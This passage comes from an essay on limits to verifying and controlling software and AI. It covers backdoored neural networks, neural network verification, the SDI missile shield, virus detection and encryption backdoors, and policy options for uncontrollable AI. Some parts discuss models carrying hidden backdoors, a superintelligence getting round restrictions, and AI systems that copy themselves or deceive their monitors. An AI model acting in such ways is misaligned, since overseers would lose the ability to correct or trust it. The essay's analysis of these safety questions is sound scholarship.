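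A failure of these assumptions could even make things worse. As long as digital signatures are secure, only the company and others who have its key can use the signature-based backdoor in the bank's model. Anyone who learned to forge the signatures could use it too. Defences that rely on cryptography would also be weaker. A forger could pass the check that Biyani and colleagues' models use to verify signatures on requests to stop. The encrypted answers that Mattsson and colleagues suggest for keeping advice from attackers would be at risk.

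For a buyer who doesn't trust the company that trained a model, these conditional results are nearly as good as unconditional ones. Banks and governments already rely heavily on similar assumptions, and it would be reckless to depend on a safeguard that works only if those assumptions are false. For a developer worried about its own model, the main limitation is that the theorems concern models someone designed to deceive, and don't show that ordinary training produces such models.

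### Verifying neural networks

Cryptography needs problems that are hard in nearly every case, so that anyone can produce a hard example on demand. Worst-case intractability leaves much more room for practical tools, as neural network verification shows.

Checking a neural network can mean deciding whether any input in a given range makes it violate a simple condition, such as keeping one output below another. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that this task is NP-complete for a very common type of network, whose units output the larger of their input and zero. If someone specifies which units are on (passing their input through) and which are off, a computer can quickly solve the linear equations and inequalities that remain. But a network with 300 units has 2 to the power of 300 patterns of on and off. Such networks can also represent any satisfiability problem, so if P differs from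 NP, no method is fast on every such network.

Researchers nevertheless hold a yearly competition between verification tools. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that a tool called α,β-CROWN came first of thirteen. It works roughly as follows:

1. Start with the permitted range of inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each unit's value.
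2. If the resulting range of outputs excludes every violation, the property is proved.
3. Otherwise, choose a unit that could be either on or off, treat the two cases separately, and calculate tighter ranges for each. Repeat until every case is settled or time runs out.

A typical property is that no small change to a given image's pixels changes the network's label for it. The benchmarks range from ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and five inputs each, to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. Each tool runs on a single rented machine and has at most six hours per benchmark, enough for 100 properties at 3.6 minutes each, for example. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and running out of time scores zero. A tool would gain points by guessing only if it were right more than 15 times in 16, so these rules favour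 abstaining over guessing, unlike the chatbot tests that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because many tools treat the network's arithmetic as exact, whereas computers round their results. When a network only just satisfies or violates a property, whether a violation appears can depend on the software that runs the network. In 2026 the organisers checked every claimed violation with one fixed program, which made the results reproducible but didn't solve the rounding problem.

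The success of these tools also limits where undetectable backdoors are possible. In a network with a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe, a small change to any input can alter the answer, so a sound tool would never certify the network as robust. If a tool regularly certifies networks trained honestly by some method, it can be used to distinguish them from backdoored ones, so nobody can plant an undetectable backdoor of that kind in networks trained by that method. However, a proof about one image rules out a backdoor only for that image and only for changes up to the size tested.

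Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights as VGG-16, and nobody can yet express most of their desired properties as ranges of numbers. Developers can make smaller networks easier to verify by training them to keep the calculated ranges narrow, though this usually makes them somewhat less accurate.

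## What earlier claims of impossibility led to: missile defence, computer viruses and encryption

Neural network verification is too young a field for anyone to know how far it will get, but some older disputes about what engineers could achieve have had decades to play out. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have argued that nobody could write trustworthy software for a missile shield, build a perfect virus detector, or give the police access to encrypted messages without exposing everyone to criminals. Only the claim about viruses was a theorem. Three well-known cases can't show how often such claims are right, but in each, engineers or governments pressed on, and people can now examine the results.

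### A missile shield that nobody could test

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was meant to destroy Soviet missiles in flight using satellites and ground-based rockets. Software would have to track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and assign a weapon to each target. David Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked for more than eight years on software for military aircraft, joined a panel advising on the SDI software and resigned in June 1985.

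Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, gave his reasons in eight short essays. One reason applies to all large programs. In most engineering, a small change in conditions produces a small change in behaviour, so a few tests cover many cases. A program has a vast number of separate states, and a tiny change can make it do something entirely different. His other main reasons were specific to missile defence:

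- Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy warheads and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of battle.
- An attack might destroy part of the network, and nobody could predict which part. Programs had coped with losing components only when failures were rare, independent and familiar from experience.
- Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before a war.
- The war would be too short for repairs. Military software had become reliable because programmers corrected it in the field, sometimes flying out to ships by helicopter.

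He also considered possible remedies. The programs people had proved correct were well under 500 lines long, and nobody had a trustworthy specification to prove the missile software against. Artificial intelligence then often meant collections of experts' rules of thumb, and he distrusted it because "one never knows when the program will fail". He wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and did not expect another 20 years of research to change that.

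This was a professional judgement rather than a theorem. *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft from the files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objected to colleagues who blurred the difference. Experienced engineers also disagreed. Brooks, who published *No Silver Bullet* in 1986, saw no reason why people could not build the software with existing technology.

Parnas concluded that Americans would never have good grounds for believing that the shield worked, not that it would certainly fail. Butler and Finelli later found a similar limit on what can be known about aircraft software. Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that a country unable to trust its shield cannot give up nuclear deterrence, so an untested shield would defeat Reagan's purpose even if it were sound.

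The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, disagreed. Its *Summer Study 1985* (1985) concluded that technology that could be developed in the next several years would put suitable software within reach, if designers chose a different architecture. The group accepted that software faced "inflexible limits" of complexity and reliability, and that only a war could test the whole system. It blamed the contractors, who had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated the software for coordinating them as an afterthought, at less than 5 per cent of the cost.

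The group preferred small clusters of satellites that would act largely on their own. Two clusters might sometimes shoot at the same missile, but the group estimated that preventing this through tight coordination would improve performance by only about 20 per cent. Independent clusters would also be easier to test. Planners could judge the whole shield from tests of its parts, as they already did with nuclear missiles. The United States had never fired all its nuclear missiles at once, but if one missile hit its target in 16 trials out of 20, planners expected about four-fifths of the force to do the same, because one missile's failure doesn't generally cause another's.

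This answer covers failures that spread from one cluster to the next, but not those that all the clusters share. Like copies of one AI model, clusters that run the same program could all misclassify a new kind of decoy as a warhead at once, and tests against familiar decoys would not reveal the problem.

The Eastport Study Group also had a more modest goal than Reagan's, a defence good enough that no Soviet planner could be sure an attack would succeed. If the Soviet Union launched 10,000 warheads and the shield stopped 90 per cent, 1,000 would get through. Such a shield might spoil a plan to destroy America's missiles in their silos, but it would not make nuclear weapons obsolete. In terms of the general form, the group changed both the method M and the guarantee G, so it and Parnas could both be right. In *Star Wars Software*, two of the group's members, Danny Cohen and Charles Seitz, later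 answered critics by pointing out that proposing national policy had not been their job.

The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, came closer to Parnas's view in 1988. It saw a "significant probability" that the shield would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war, with its performance dropping by 90 per cent or more. The SDI's managers replied that the problems were manageable, and that the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis defence system had entered service without complete tests. Supporters also pointed to the telephone network as a huge system that worked, but engineers had made it dependable through years of use and correction, which a missile shield would never have.

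Nobody settled the question by experiment, because the government ended the programme in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, without having built the shield. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, had already found that the programme's aims and design had changed repeatedly over nearly a decade. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023) reprints a 1993 article in which two former directors of the programme defend what it achieved with $30 billion.

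Later American systems have aimed to stop much smaller attacks. *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) puts total American spending on missile defence at more than $500 billion over some seven decades, and reports that no system has demonstrated that it could intercept even one warhead under the conditions expected in a nuclear attack. Its case rests largely on decoys, other countermeasures and the number of missiles, so it supports doubts about the shield but doesn't show that software is the obstacle.

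In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new shield, later called Golden Dome, against missiles from any adversary. By September 2026 its goals had shrunk too. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the first stage, due in 2028, will focus on defending against surprise attacks on American leaders and attacks by rogue states. The Pentagon expects its programme to cost $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that fully carried out Trump's order.

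The designers seem to have taken Eastport's advice. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests concentrated on command software, and that the programme's deputy director calls the architecture "absolutely based on disaggregation". Money may run out before anyone learns how well this works. Lawrence (2026), in *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*, reports that in November the Senate committee in charge of spending proposed deep cuts to the programme's funding request.

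### A detector that cannot exist

The claim about viruses had a proof from the start. Fred Cohen, then a graduate student in California, published it in *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1984). He defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, which may differ from the original. Suppose that D is a perfect detector, and consider this program:

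```
run D on the text of this program
if D returns "virus", stop
otherwise, infect another program
```

As in Strachey's proof, whatever D returns about this program is wrong, so D cannot exist. In 2000, David Chess and Steve White of IBM strengthened the result by proving that some viruses that change form as they spread cannot be detected without errors by any program, even one written after programmers have captured and studied the virus.

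Cohen also tested a virus on a shared Unix computer, and in each of five trials it gave him complete control in less than an hour. He saw that limiting sharing was another defence besides detection, because a virus can spread only where people share programs or data. Complete isolation would stop it, but he thought few people would accept that.

The security industry worked on easier versions of Cohen's problem. The first antivirus products, in the late 1980s, looked for fragments of known viruses, a syntactic property that a scanner can check quickly. When virus writers began to disguise their code, the companies added tools that ran a suspicious program in a simulated computer and watched what it did. These detectors inevitably miss some viruses and raise some false alarms. The best products now stop more than 99 per cent of the samples in laboratory tests. But AV-TEST, a German testing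 laboratory, registers about 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day, and a product that missed 1 per cent of them would miss about 4,500 a day. Attackers can also buy the same products and adjust a virus until they no longer detect it.

A second approach, code signing, avoids the need to recognise viruses. A publisher attaches a digital signature to a program, and the device runs only programs with an approved signature. Checking that a signature is valid is easy, whereas no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a virus. Since 2008 iPhones have normally run only apps that Apple has approved, and have kept each app in a sandbox. In Pérez-Acle's terms, Apple admits a checkable set of programs that includes most of what its customers want, and turns away many harmless ones.

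This kind of gatekeeping seems to help. In 2018, Google detected potentially harmful apps on 0.08 per cent of Android devices that installed apps only from its own shop, compared with 0.68 per cent of devices that also used other sources. Gatekeeping probably doesn't account for the whole difference, because Google could count only the apps it detected, and people who install software from elsewhere may take more risks in other ways.

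Blocking a route by which viruses spread can help as much as improving the software that detects them. Windows used to run programs automatically from any USB stick, and several families of worms spread that way. Microsoft switched this off on older versions of Windows in early 2011. It reported that by May, infections by those worms were 59 per cent below the 2010 rate on Windows XP and 74 per cent below it on Vista.

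Determined attackers still got through every one of these defences. The makers of Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, signed it with keys stolen from two Taiwanese companies. The network that ran Iran's nuclear centrifuges was cut off from the internet, but Stuxnet reached it anyway, probably on a USB stick. In 2020 the American company SolarWinds found that intruders had inserted malicious code into its software before the company signed it, and that up to 18,000 customers had installed the compromised version. Criminals who lock victims' files collected more than $1.1 billion in ransoms in 2023. A defence can also cause damage itself, as the safety plate in the Fermi reactor did. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers.

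These attackers exploited stolen keys, misplaced trust and slow repairs, which would have remained problems even with a perfect virus detector, so their success did not depend on Cohen's theorem. Imperfect protection has still been worth having because most infections do limited harm. The victim restores the files from a backup, and the antivirus company adds the new virus to its list before the virus reaches most other customers. If a missile shield fails in its first battle, there is no similar chance to recover and try again.

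### A key that only the police can use

Messages with end-to-end encryption can be read only on the sender's and recipient's devices, so the company that carries them has nothing useful to give to police with a warrant. In 2014 James Comey, then director of the FBI, began urging technology companies to find a way to provide access. Fifteen security specialists, including Harold Abelson, Ross Anderson and Ronald Rivest, replied in *Keys Under Doormats* (2015) that any such system would endanger everyone who relied on encryption. They gave three main reasons:

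1. Good systems destroy each message's key soon after use, so that a later theft reveals nothing. Police access would require someone to keep the ability to decrypt.
2. Access would make systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more security flaws.
3. Whoever held the keys would become an extremely attractive target.

They also asked which governments would get access, since a company that obeys one country's police will find it hard to refuse another's.

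This claim relies on a judgement about organisations, not a theorem about cryptography. Software can easily encrypt a message's key twice, once for the recipient and once for the police, so that nobody without one of the two private keys can read the message. But the encryption can't stop a thief who has copied the police key from reading it too. Abelson and colleagues judged that no organisation could protect such a valuable key while thousands of officers needed to use it.

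There is good evidence that intruders can exploit wiretapping systems built for the authorities. In 2004 and 2005 intruders secretly switched on the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. In 2024 American officials discovered that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies, and reportedly into the systems that carried out court-ordered wiretaps. That December, officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

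But companies already guard keys of comparable value. Anyone who stole Apple's key for signing iPhone updates could do enormous damage, and no such theft is publicly known. In 2018 Ray Ozzie, a former chief software architect at Microsoft, proposed that phone makers guard keys for unlocking phones in the same way. Critics answered that few people use a signing key, whereas police would need the unlocking keys every day. Signing keys aren't always safe, though. In 2023 Chinese hackers used one of Microsoft's to read American officials' email.

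Governments continued to insist that engineers could do better. When a journalist objected in 2017 that mathematics stood in the way, Australia's prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, replied that the laws of mathematics were commendable but only the law of Australia applied in Australia. Two British intelligence officials, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, made a more serious proposal in 2018, in which a company would secretly add the police to a suspect's conversation as an extra participant. The encryption would stay intact, but the company would have to deceive the user about who was listening, and anyone who gained control of its systems could eavesdrop in the same way.

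Apple tried another route in 2021, when it planned to have iPhones check photographs against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them. Within two weeks, outsiders had made pairs of different pictures that Apple's matching function treated as identical. Apple had planned further checks to catch such errors, but it abandoned the scheme in 2022.

Cryptographers have since proved part of what was only a judgement in 2015. Matthew Green (one of the 15 specialists), Gabriel Kaptchuk and Gijs Van Laer (2021) asked whether a system could open messages only under a valid warrant and make any abuse visible. They found that standard cryptographic tools are enough in principle if the police need only messages sent after the warrant takes effect. If the police also need earlier messages, the system requires a kind of encryption that nobody knows how to build in a practical form. This second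 result is conditional and covers only systems that meet their definition, but it does suggest that governments could more easily get a workable system if they didn't ask for earlier messages.

In 2026 the law on encryption varies by jurisdiction. A 1994 American law requires telephone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps, but not to decrypt messages for which they have no key. Australia can order companies to help the police, though not to build in a "systemic weakness". In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against a Russian demand that would have weakened encryption for all users of the messaging service Telegram. The European Union's governments agreed in November 2025 to drop compulsory scanning of private messages from a proposed law on child abuse, and took that position into talks with the European Parliament.

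Britain has gone further than most democracies and can secretly order a company to maintain the ability to hand over data. In early 2025 the press revealed an order to Apple concerning encrypted backups, and Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to new British users instead of building a way in. American officials said in August that Britain had withdrawn the demand, but the press soon reported a second order, limited to British users. Companies are forbidden to reveal such orders, so outsiders can't be sure how many exist.

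Police have mostly got round encryption by attacking particular devices and services. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted telephone network popular with criminals, and by 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. This approach gives police access to some suspects' messages rather than everyone's. But an agency that relies on a software flaw has a reason to keep it secret rather than have it fixed. America's National Security Agency lost control of a tool that exploited one such flaw, and in 2017 the WannaCry worm used it to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

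More than a decade after *Keys Under Doormats*, no government has introduced a general access system that independent specialists widely accept as secure. Abelson and colleagues would have predicted this, but it supports their view less strongly than it might seem, because the companies with the best engineers have had little wish to build such a system.

### From "nobody can make it safe" to "nobody should build it"

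The three claims led to different responses. Parnas wanted the government to stop pretending that it could build the missile software, and Abelson and colleagues opposed compulsory access to encrypted data. But nobody gave up computers because of Cohen's theorem, since people would have lost far too much. Policy therefore depends on what else is at stake as well as on what engineers can't do.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, restates the view that partial safety is not enough where humanity's survival is at stake. He infers that nobody should build systems that people cannot control. Even if his technical claims are right, this needs further premises. Let r be the chance of a catastrophe if a country builds such a system and r₀ the chance if it doesn't. Let L be the loss in a catastrophe and B the benefits that the country would otherwise give up.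 If people judge by expected results, abstaining is better when

> (r − r₀) × L > B

A theorem about checkers determines none of these four quantities. It doesn't even show that r is above zero, since a system that nobody can certify may still be harmless. If L is enormous, even a small difference between r and r₀ justifies abstaining, but there has to be a difference. Suppose a country would run a 1 per cent risk by building the system, and rivals would create a 0.9 per cent risk if it held back. Abstaining would then remove only a tenth of the danger.

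This is why many people who favour abstaining want a ban that covers everyone. The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), whose signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development can proceed "safely and controllably". That condition doesn't require a proof, so people could meet it even if every impossibility theorem is correct. Yampolskiy's position is harder to turn into policy. If control is impossible in principle, further research won't make it safe to lift the ban, so governments would have to enforce it forever. Yet he writes that, as technology advances, people "will eventually be forced" to deal with the hardest case.

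Others accept that perfect control is impossible but recommend something short of a ban. Each proposal needs its own premises:

| Policy | Stakes | Benefits | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not build | A failure could be irreversible, and its risk is too high to accept | The benefits are worth less than the risk avoided | Rivals also refrain, and governments can detect cheating |
| Build only restricted designs | The harm that a restricted system could still do is tolerable | A restricted system does most of what people need | Developers can't profit by removing the restrictions |
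| Make developers pay for harm | Victims and courts survive, and developers can afford the damages | Developers who pay for harm will still build what is worth having | Courts can trace the harm to its cause |
| Monitor and correct | Early failures are small, and warning signs come in time | Use teaches people things that tests can't | Somebody has the power to stop the system |

The case for restricted designs resembles the case for signed apps. Apple could impose its restrictions because it controls the phone, and customers accepted them because they still got most of the software they wanted. Restrictions may reduce an AI agent's usefulness more, because that usefulness may depend more on the freedom they remove. Yampolskiy thinks such limits would be temporary at best for a superintelligence, which might find a way round them. That objection applies little to limits on today's weaker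 systems, and it would not excuse a developer who had already removed them.

Liability works least well for the largest harms. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $100 trillion of damage, it could pay for only 1 per cent of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to be careful. As a partial remedy, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse, and that developers be required to carry insurance. This works only if small accidents happen before a large one. Software companies have long avoided most liability by disclaiming responsibility in their licences, as Parnas remarked in 1985. The European Union is limiting this with a directive that treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable for defects without having been negligent. Member states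 have until 9 December 2026 to put it into effect.

Monitoring has the best record of these policies, because it is how the antivirus industry works. Companies find a new virus on a few machines and protect the rest. This works only if the virus spreads slowly enough and cannot disable every computer that could deliver the cure. Missile defence meets neither condition, because its first real failure would come during a war that would be over before anyone could correct the program. Most mistakes AI systems make today are more like viruses. A system that could copy itself widely or deceive the people watching it would be more like missile defence, and a regulator who relies on monitoring has to recognise when a system gains these abilities, before it causes serious harm.
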